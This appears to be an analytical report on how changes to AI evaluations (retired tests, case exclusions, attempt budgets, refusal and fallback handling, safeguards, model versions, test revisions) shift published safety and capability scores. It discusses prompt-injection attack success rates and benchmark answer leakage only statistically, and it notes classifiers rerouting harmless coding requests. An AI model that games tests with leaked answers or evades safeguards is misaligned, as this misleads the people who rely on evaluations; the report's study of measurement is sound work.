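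Anthropic's tests of AI research skill are a harder case. Anthropic used to treat them as "rule-out" tests: if a model failed, the company could be confident that it was not yet able to speed up AI research dangerously. Opus 5 beats the top human threshold on all but two of the tasks, so the suite can no longer rule anything out. Anthropic still publishes results for one unsaturated task and for the tasks with no maximum score, as a comparison with earlier models. But it now bases its decision on its staff's experience of working with the model, a broad index of capabilities, and internal measures, only partly published for competitive reasons, of how far AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic is open about this, and it would be wrong to rest the decision on an uninformative test, but outsiders can't examine the staff's experience as they could the old tests' thresholds and results.

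### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented test retirement of 2026 is that of SWE-bench Verified, a capability test made up of 500 programming tasks drawn from real software projects. The test also had a safety use. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model's ability to complete such tasks on its own was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

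OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tasks were flawed. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some automatic checks rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

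Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description.

The published figures show flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If no model could legitimately pass those, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark may have had only about three points of room left instead of the apparent 19. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so the true ceiling could be a little higher. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs that it had seen the answers.

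OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor and admitted that it had found some leaked answers there too, though fewer. This is about as good as a retirement notice gets, because it supports its reasons with numbers and tells readers the weaknesses of the replacement. Readers are also free to disagree. Anthropic still had a section on SWE-bench Verified in its Opus 5 card in July, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page keeps the benchmark available under the label "Flawed", which preserves the series and warns readers.

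### Removing a whole risk category

A developer can also stop tracking a type of risk, which ends every score in that category. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model poses severe risks, tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached the "medium" level in that category.

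OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The new version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and argued that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

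OpenAI announced that it had removed persuasion from the tracked categories and recorded the removal in the framework's change log. The reasoning is fairly consistent, since a framework for catastrophes has to leave some risks out. But a risk can be worth measuring even if it doesn't belong in such a framework, and none of the replacements produces a score that readers could compare from one model to the next. OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked categories, but it moved them to a list of areas for further research, which it did not do with persuasion.

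The same revision abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. The last public rating for persuasion therefore uses a category and a scale that no longer exist. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the removal of the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

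### Losses behind a steady total

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) measured how often a total hides this sort of loss, though they studied disclosure rather than safety scores. For 41 model releases or groups of releases, they checked whether the developer's documents met 24 requirements for describing how it had trained the model, such as where the data came from and how much computing power it used. They then compared successive releases within ten model families.

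Across 24 comparisons, later releases added 28 items of disclosure and dropped 38. The net loss was only 10 items, less than half an item per comparison, even though there were 66 individual changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17 out of 24, although OLMo 3 added three items and dropped three others. Llama 3.1 scored two points higher than Llama 2 but dropped two items, including the mix of languages in its training data.

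These comparisons are descriptive, and some pair a model with a related one that isn't a true successor. ChatGPT did the first round of coding, and the two authors then checked all of it, though the second reviewed existing records rather than scoring afresh. A "loss" doesn't mean that a developer withdrew anything. Islam and Zaman counted earlier information toward a later model only if the developer said it still applied. This strict rule is also useful for safety tests, where an old result is evidence about a new model only if the developer has checked that it still holds.

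### Rules for retiring a test

Saturated tests are good candidates for retirement because they take time to run, add a nearly constant number to the average, and can mislead. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks give a false sense of security. In its own results, single attacks from the IPI benchmark succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, but an attacker that had adapted to its test scenarios succeeded in 7% of attempts when the same model was working as a coding agent. The scenarios differ, so the gap isn't purely due to adaptation, but a developer that published only the first figure would make the model look safer than it is. There is even more reason to retire a test with leaked answers or faulty grading.

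These reasons justify taking a test out of the headline results, but most don't justify ceasing to run it. Programmers keep old tests to confirm that everything that worked before still works. In SWE-bench, a model has to pass these "regression tests" as well as fix the fault. OpenAI does something similar when it checks Astra against jailbreaks it found in earlier testing periods. The same approach would suit the two prompt-injection tests that OpenAI retired in the same card.

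Such a check can be small. Suppose the old model failed 1% of a saturated test, and the developer keeps 200 of the test's cases and agrees to investigate if a new model fails six or more. A new model with the same 1% failure rate would trigger an investigation less than 2% of the time, while one with a 5% failure rate would trigger it about 94% of the time. For comparison, OpenAI ran more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks for the Astra card. Tests that need human experts cost far more, and for those an occasional check is a reasonable compromise.

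A safety test can still be useful after its answers leak. A pass then means little, but a failure still suggests a problem, perhaps a more serious one if the model has seen the right answer. If the test rejects correct answers, however, a failure also means little.

When a developer retires a test, readers need its final score, the reason for retiring it and a replacement test. The cases above vary in how much of this they include.

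| What the developer removed | Reason it gave | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Standard disallowed-content set | Saturation | Production Benchmarks |
| OpenAI's separate harassment category | Overlap with hate | Merged hate category |
| OpenAI's two prompt-injection tests | Saturation | GPT-Red attacks |
| Anthropic's use of ART | Saturation | IPI benchmark |
| Anthropic's use of CyberGym | Saturation | CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym |
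| OpenAI's use of SWE-bench Verified | Faulty checks and leaked answers | SWE-bench Pro |
| OpenAI's persuasion category | Outside its definition of severe harm | Policies and investigations, without a score |

The table gives a reason for every removal, and a successor test with scores for all but the last. When developers retire a test, the step they most often neglect is publishing final scores on it. Those scores should cover both the outgoing model and the new one, and appear in the same card as the replacement test's first results. OpenAI did this for the Standard set in August 2025, when it published results on both the old and new sets for the GPT-5 models and their predecessors. When it dropped the two prompt-injection tests a year later, it gave the reason and the replacement but no score for Astra on either test, so readers cannot check whether Astra would have done as well as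 the models before it.

A developer that publishes an average should also recalculate the old averages without the retired test. Doing so would have exposed the false gain from dropping test E. After merging tests, the developer should still report their scores separately for at least one more model. If a removed category has no scored replacement, the developer should say so, because readers may otherwise assume the risk has gone away.

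## Changing which cases, attempts and model versions are counted

A developer can keep every test, rubric and grader the same and still change the score by changing what gets counted. Many of these changes affect the denominator, the number the developer divides passes or failures by. Others affect how many attempts make up one result, or which version of the model takes the test.

### Leaving cases out

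Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 cases. The developer reads the failures, decides that 60 of the prompts were ambiguous, and removes them. That leaves 40 failures in 940 cases, so the failure rate drops from 10% to 4.3%.

Even if all 60 prompts are ambiguous, removing them biases the pass rate because the developer looked for ambiguity only among the failures. If a tenth of the passes and a tenth of the failures are ambiguous, a review of the whole set would remove 90 passes and 10 failures. That leaves 810 passes in 900 cases, which is still 90%.

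Comparing the old and new models on the trimmed set is still biased, because the cases were chosen using only one model's failures. Building a replacement test from one model's failures causes the same problem. Suppose the two models are equally safe, each failing 100 of the original 1,000 cases, with 40 failures in common. Removing 60 of the new model's failures removes only about 24 of the old model's. The old model then fails about 76 of the remaining 940 cases, or 8.1%, while the new model fails 40, or 4.3%.

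Excluding cases is much safer when the reason has nothing to do with how the developer's new model performed. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI later stopped using, began this way. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, to select 500.

OpenAI then left out some of the 500 as well. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives GPT-4.1 a score of 54.6%, based on only 477 problems because the other 23 would not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI lists all 23 and adds that the score would be 52.1% if they were counted as failures. If GPT-4.1 had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%, so readers can work out the range of possible scores.

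Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI itself uses 484. A model that solved the same 260 problems in each case would score 54.5% on OpenAI's set, 53.7% on Epoch AI's, 53.2% on Anthropic's earlier set and 52.0% on the full one. OpenAI's choice doesn't distort comparisons among its own models if they are all tested on the same 477 problems, but it could raise their scores by up to 2.5 points relative to those of a rival that used all 500.

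### Messages or conversations

If a model sends 20 messages in each of 100 conversations, and 30 of those conversations contain one violation each, then 1,970 of its 2,000 messages are safe. It scores 98.5% by message but 70% by conversation.

In OpenAI's dynamic mental-health tests, a simulated user talks to the model at length. OpenAI defines the metric in both the GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra cards as the share of the model's messages that do not violate policy. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, however, OpenAI first introduces it as a check on "whether any assistant response violates policy", so a hurried reader could think that each conversation gets a single score.

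The card does not give the length of these conversations, so readers can't convert the share of replies without a violation into the share of conversations without one. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% on self-harm, counted by reply. If each conversation contained ten replies, anywhere from 13% to 91% of conversations could be free of violations. The share would be 13% if no conversation had more than one bad reply, and 91% if every conversation with a bad reply had ten.

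A per-message score also depends on how many harmless messages the conversation contains. In the first example, if the conversations with the simulated user were twice as long and the model still committed 30 violations, the score would rise from 98.5% to 99.25%.

Counting by conversation is less sensitive to partial progress than counting by message. A model that used to commit five violations in every conversation and now commits one has improved a lot, but its conversation score stays at zero. The conversation figure is still probably the better headline, because for a person in crisis, one dangerous reply may matter more than the 19 good ones around it. Both figures come from the same graded answers, so developers can publish both without extra grading.

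In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI published two measures of factual errors, the percentage of claims that were wrong and the percentage of responses with at least one wrong claim. In the Astra card, it kept the second, stricter measure but replaced the first with the rate at which the model repeats a specific error that a user had flagged.

### One attempt or fifteen

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

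1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that resists 99% of single attacks therefore fails against 14% of attackers who try 15 times. A developer could report a large improvement for the same model by switching from the 15-attempt rate to the single-attempt rate.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran 1,810 prompt-injection attacks against OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula turns those results into rough figures for other attempt budgets:

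| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 15 (reported) | 8.5% | 27.0% | 18.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 45% | 88% | 43 | 2.0 |

As the number of attempts grows, the gap in points widens and the ratio shrinks, so a developer could choose a number that suits the comparison it wanted to make. With enough attempts, both models would fail almost every time and the ratio would approach 1.

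Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, single attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 7.2% over 15 attempts, but Anthropic's estimate was 5.5%. For Astra, the 15-attempt figure alone is compatible with any single-attempt rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The rate would be 8.5% if attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never worked in the rest.

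OpenAI charts results for budgets of 1, 10 and 15 attempts, and in its text quotes the result for 15, the least flattering of the three. OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection instead reports an average per query, and Astra scored 99.79% on it. Comparing that score with the 91.5% implied by Gray Swan's test means comparing different attempt budgets as well as different attacks.

Matching the number of attempts does not make two results comparable if they come from different sets of attacks. Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% over 15 attempts, which looks far better than Astra's 8.5%, but Anthropic used a set of 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used one of 1,810.

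### Episodes that never reached the grader

Sometimes a case never reaches the grader, and the software has to store something in place of a verdict. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found a large error of this kind on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents run by researchers known for demanding rigorous evaluation.

One of HAL's tests asks an agent to change flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it, using both a Tool-Calling set-up written for this test and HAL's own general-purpose agent, the Generalist. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than the Tool-Calling set-up, and a reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are worse at specialized work.

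An episode formally ends, and the grader runs, only when the agent calls a particular tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist agent often sent a closing message and quit without triggering either. As a result, the grader scored 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL recorded the ungraded episodes as failures.

Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded episodes and applied the test's own scoring rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the 13-point gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. The rule passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass some of them. On tasks that require changing the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu found 23 ungraded episodes in which the agent had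 made the required change but HAL had recorded a failure.

Here the error lowered the score. Dropping the ungraded episodes would have made it too high. The Generalist's accuracy would have been about 0.59 if the grader scored about half of the episodes on those 41 tasks too. The better figure, 0.43, is roughly midway between the results of the two shortcuts.

In a test that counts violations, the same default of storing a zero for each ungraded episode would record those episodes as having no violation. A model with half its episodes ungraded could then appear to have about half its true violation rate.

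HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and marked the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, but did not change the archived numbers. Liu proposes that every leaderboard print the graded fraction beside the score, as in "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". This would be easy to add, and most researchers would be doing it for the first time. Liu cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

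A scoring program can also process every response but fail to find the final answer in some of them. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI used an AI model to pick out the final answer to each question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, instead of a program that searches for a fixed pattern. The change moved GPT-4.1's score by less than a point but raised the older GPT-4o's from about 46% to 54%. OpenAI's table lists GPT-4.1 at 66.3% and GPT-4o at 46.0%, which is apparently the pattern-search figure. Using the AI model for both reduces GPT-4.1's lead from about 20 points to about 12. OpenAI disclosed this information in a footnote.

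### Refusals and answers from another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead. API users whose prompts were flagged got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

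Evaluators therefore had to decide what to do with a refusal. In Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), they use one setting to either name a fallback model or let the refusal stand. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares how several organizations handled refusals.

Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the fallback answers when it ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also counts the fallback answers in its main scores, but Vals AI published a second set that counts refusals as failures. In the second set, Fable 5's overall index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its GPQA rank from second to 94th.

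Vals AI repeated the exercise for the next model. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that another model helped on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, and on 195 of 262 in a test called SRE Bench. These counts make it possible to calculate a third treatment, shown in the last row below, which leaves those tasks out.

| Treatment of tasks with help from another model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
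|---|---|---|
| Count the result as Fable 5.1's | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Count every such task as a failure | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Leave the tasks out | 86.5% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, the score changes by a factor of four depending on how the tasks blocked by the classifiers are counted. The highest score is also the least reliable, because it counts only the 67 tasks that the classifiers let through, which may be easier than the blocked tasks or differ from them in other ways.

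An evaluator can make the third treatment fairer by scoring rival models on the same subset. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, did this. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that switched to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% for both groups combined. That combined rate implies that about 15% of tasks switched, but the article reports refusals on about 35% of tasks. The two percentages probably have different denominators, which the article doesn't explain.

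Reports also count fallbacks in different units. Anthropic said they occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis found them in 8% of tasks. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens, the chunks of text a model generates. A fallback answer to a short question uses few tokens, so the share of tokens can be lower than the share of tasks. The 8% and 4% figures therefore do not show that fallbacks have halved since June.

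Counting refusals as failures can make a developer's results look better or worse, depending on the test. On a test of skills that customers want, it makes the model look less capable, which hurts the developer. On a test of a dangerous skill, it makes the model look less able to do harm, which helps the developer. On a test of harmful requests, a refusal is normally counted as a pass. A developer that publishes all three kinds of result needs to state how it counts refusals in each one.

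### With or without safeguards

During a test, a developer can leave a model's safeguards on or switch them off, including its fallback to another model. On hacking tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because classifiers caught the requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored far higher. Fable 5's result describes what a customer can get from the product, while Mythos 5's is closer to what an attacker could get by defeating the classifiers.

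Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers need results both with and without safeguards. A model with dangerous skills and reliable refusals may be suitable for a monitored API, but releasing its weights would be reckless, since anyone could then remove the refusals. Results with safeguards alone can't distinguish that model from a harmless one. When they reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5 and that Anthropic had published only results from a "low-refusal" version of its models. OpenAI's report on o1 included both.

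OpenAI runs its main disallowed-content tests without the product's extra safeguards, but it runs its tests for users under 18 with age protections in place. For one set of tests in the Astra card, OpenAI reports results with and without the safeguard, which is a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. In these tests, the model works in simulated office software, and OpenAI counts unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases.

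| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 |

Without the policy, Astra's lead is three times as large. If a developer had published only the first row for GPT-5.6 Sol and then switched to the second row in its next card, it could have shown a drop of 10.8 points without training a new model.

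The Gray Swan comparison is less clear. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a saved version of the model) of Astra, but doesn't describe the set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol ran without equivalent safeguards, Astra's safeguards account for part of the 18.5-point gap.

A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing the model's name. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software test, about 10 points below the June result. Mercor attributes most of the change to a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Nearly all the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on a separate test of professional office work barely changed (43.6% to 43.3%),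 which fits Mercor's explanation. Reports of Fable 5's APEX-SWE score therefore need to include the month of the test.

### Matching a score to the model on sale

The comparison columns in system cards have a related problem. OpenAI takes its figures for older models from the latest versions, which may differ from the ones it launched. Suppose a model scored 90% at launch, an update lowered that to 86%, and its successor scores 89%. The new card would show a gain of 3 points, although the successor scores slightly lower than the original did at launch. If updates had improved the old model, the card would understate the progress since launch. Using the latest version makes sense for customers deciding whether to switch today. To track safety over several years, readers would also need the launch version's score, or at least a date for each version.

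Outsiders can rarely identify the model version for themselves. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see whether a customer could trace a published safety evaluation to the model that answers a request.

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names in its API | 9 |
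| Safety results as numbers | 7 |
| A public list of which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed version customers can call | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model they reach is the one evaluated | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company in the fourth row, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some results for dangerous skills are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is cautious, but those numbers do not describe the released version.

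An auditor can't tell from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card which dated version of the model produced the published scores, and this is typical. The card discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers names with dates, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't connect the two. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a customer who never changed their code would have used a series of different models.

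The study measures what companies disclose, so it is not evidence that any of them swapped a model after testing it. One researcher did all the scoring, though the other audited the evidence afterwards. The study also found that the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a fingerprint of its contents and keeps older versions available, which lets an evaluator return to the exact version they tested.

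Researchers could instead test the model again themselves, but the terms of service may forbid it. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking directly or have clauses about competing products that could cover it. Researchers may therefore need a company's permission to do their own overlap run to check its score.

### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate each model, much as chess players are rated from their game results.

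*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and that Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Companies could see the scores privately and did not have to publish them all. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and also submits models to Arena.

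Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it keeps the higher score. With margins of about 21 points either way, as in the Cohere test, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true rating.

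Arena's second argument is stronger. The site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and the new votes dilute the lucky early ones. Arena estimated that the remaining boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls toward zero as more votes arrive. It also objected that the larger boost in the team's simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. A company that uses the site to find a better variant has made a real improvement, at least as Arena's voters judge it.

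Arena has since adopted some of the team's recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April 30, still lets companies test several private variants and withdraw them. But Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release, and it publishes a list of retired models. A company that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the version on the site and the released version are identical. Once the test of a public model has started, the company can't stop it or withhold the score. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a strict limit on private variants and permanent publication of every score, but the policy includes neither.

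The same selection can happen inside a company, where outsiders can't count the variants. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each with a true violation rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 independent safety cases. By chance alone, the best checkpoint would have a measured rate of about 3.9%. If the developer releases that checkpoint and publishes the 3.9%, the figure correctly reports the test run but understates the model's true rate. Testing the chosen checkpoint on 1,000 fresh cases would, on average, give 5%.

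## Comparing scores across versions of a test

A developer that has to revise a safety test can continue its series of scores if it measures how the revision affects them. The most direct method is an overlap run, in which the developer runs the old model on the new test to get the score S(M1, I2).

### What an overlap run needs

How much work this takes depends on which part of the instrument changed.

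| What changed | What the developer does for the old model |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | Recount the saved verdicts |
| Rubric or grader | Score the saved answers again |
| Test cases, prompts, tools or safeguards | Run the model on the new test |

A developer can recount and re-grade with little effort if it saved the right records, but final scores alone are not enough. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the grader's input, the rubric and the decision alongside each submission. The developer should also keep the old grader in working order. If the grader is an AI model and its maker withdraws it, nobody can score a new model under the old version of the test.

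Re-grading the same answers is also more precise than running the model again. If a new grader changes 20 verdicts out of 1,000, the margin of error on the shift is about 0.9 points either way, because the other 980 answers add no noise. If a model passes 90% of the time, comparing its scores on two different sets of 1,000 cases gives a margin of about 2.6 points.

When a test gains new cases, evaluators have to run the old model on them to compare scores. They need the same version that produced the old score, which may no longer be available. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, revised its main set of tasks in January. It had run two older models on the new tasks before their developer retired them, though it had to use its old testing software for both.

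A careful developer also reruns the old model on the old test at the same time. If the rerun's score differs from the stored one, either the difference is due to chance or something other than the test has changed, such as the model served under that name. A rerun would have helped explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates rose between two versions of OpenAI's alignment tests.

The developer should then publish four scores, for both models under both versions, with the number of cases behind each. The new model's score on the old test is needed even though that test is being retired, because it shows whether the revision affects both models' scores similarly.

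### Why one overlap model may not be enough

In this invented example, the scores are the percentage of safe answers.

| | Old test | New test | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| Model B | 88 | 87 | −1 |

Judging by model A's scores, the new test is 6 points harder. A developer that had run only model A on both versions would add 6 points to model B's new score and report the result as equivalent to 93 on the old test, but B actually scores 88 there. The ranking also changes, with A leading by 2 points on the old test and B leading by 3 on the new one.

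Neither ranking is wrong. The new test might contain more long conversations, in which A tends to give way. But no single correction converts scores from one version to the other, since A's score shifts by 6 points and B's by 1. If chance could explain the 5-point difference between these shifts, the average shift is an adequate correction. Otherwise, the two versions measure somewhat different things. Running more overlap models, particularly models of different strengths from several developers, gives a better estimate of how much the shift varies.

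### METR's revision of its time-horizon tasks

METR's January update shows how large these differences can be. It concerns capability rather than safety, but the measurement problem is the same. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time.

The old version, TH1, had 170 tasks. For the new version, TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, leaving 102 unchanged and bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by a shortcut. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

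METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed too much adaptation, or had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. It lists both estimates for seven models:

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
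| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If METR had re-run only Sonnet 3.7, it would have found a 7% increase. Applying that increase to the other models would have given 148 minutes instead of 214 for GPT-5, and 9.1 minutes instead of 3.6 for the later GPT-4.

Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looks faster. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the later GPT-4's under TH1 and is 59 times as long under TH1.1. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the new suite better overall. For instance, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

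METR points out that most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, as METR partly acknowledges, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share many tasks, so their estimates should differ less than that.

METR had also changed its testing software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, so it ran some models on every combination of tasks and software. These are the horizons in minutes:

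| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice of software hardly matters on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the old ones, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them. The new tasks therefore lengthened o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria but by 53% under Inspect. These estimates have wide margins of error, but a developer that changes both the tasks and the software and tests only the combinations in the first and last columns can't separate the two effects at all.

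A test's statistical method is part of the measurement, so changing it can change scores even when the tasks stay the same. In March, METR (2026) found a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Correcting the mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

Some revisions change the scores but have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time moved by about 20% because the change affected old and new models differently.

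### Re-grading and its failures

Re-grading keeps the model's answers fixed, so it seems like the safest kind of overlap run, but it depends on the new grader interpreting old files correctly. Liu, who also found HAL's ungraded episodes, showed how this can go wrong.

τ²-bench tests AI agents on customer service for a simulated bank, airline and telecom company. It includes a command for scoring saved conversations with newer grading code. Liu applied four versions of the code to public files and found three quite different results.

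A correction that only raises scores can still change the ranking if it raises some more than others. For banking, the maintainers had announced a set of grading fixes, warned that scores from before and after the fixes were not comparable, and said the fixes would raise scores, with one possible exception. In the conversations Liu compared, no pass became a fail, but the re-grade reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

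The maintainers had changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. They listed the changes but didn't warn that scores from the two versions might not be comparable. Re-grading four older result files under the new criteria changed 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores shifted by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

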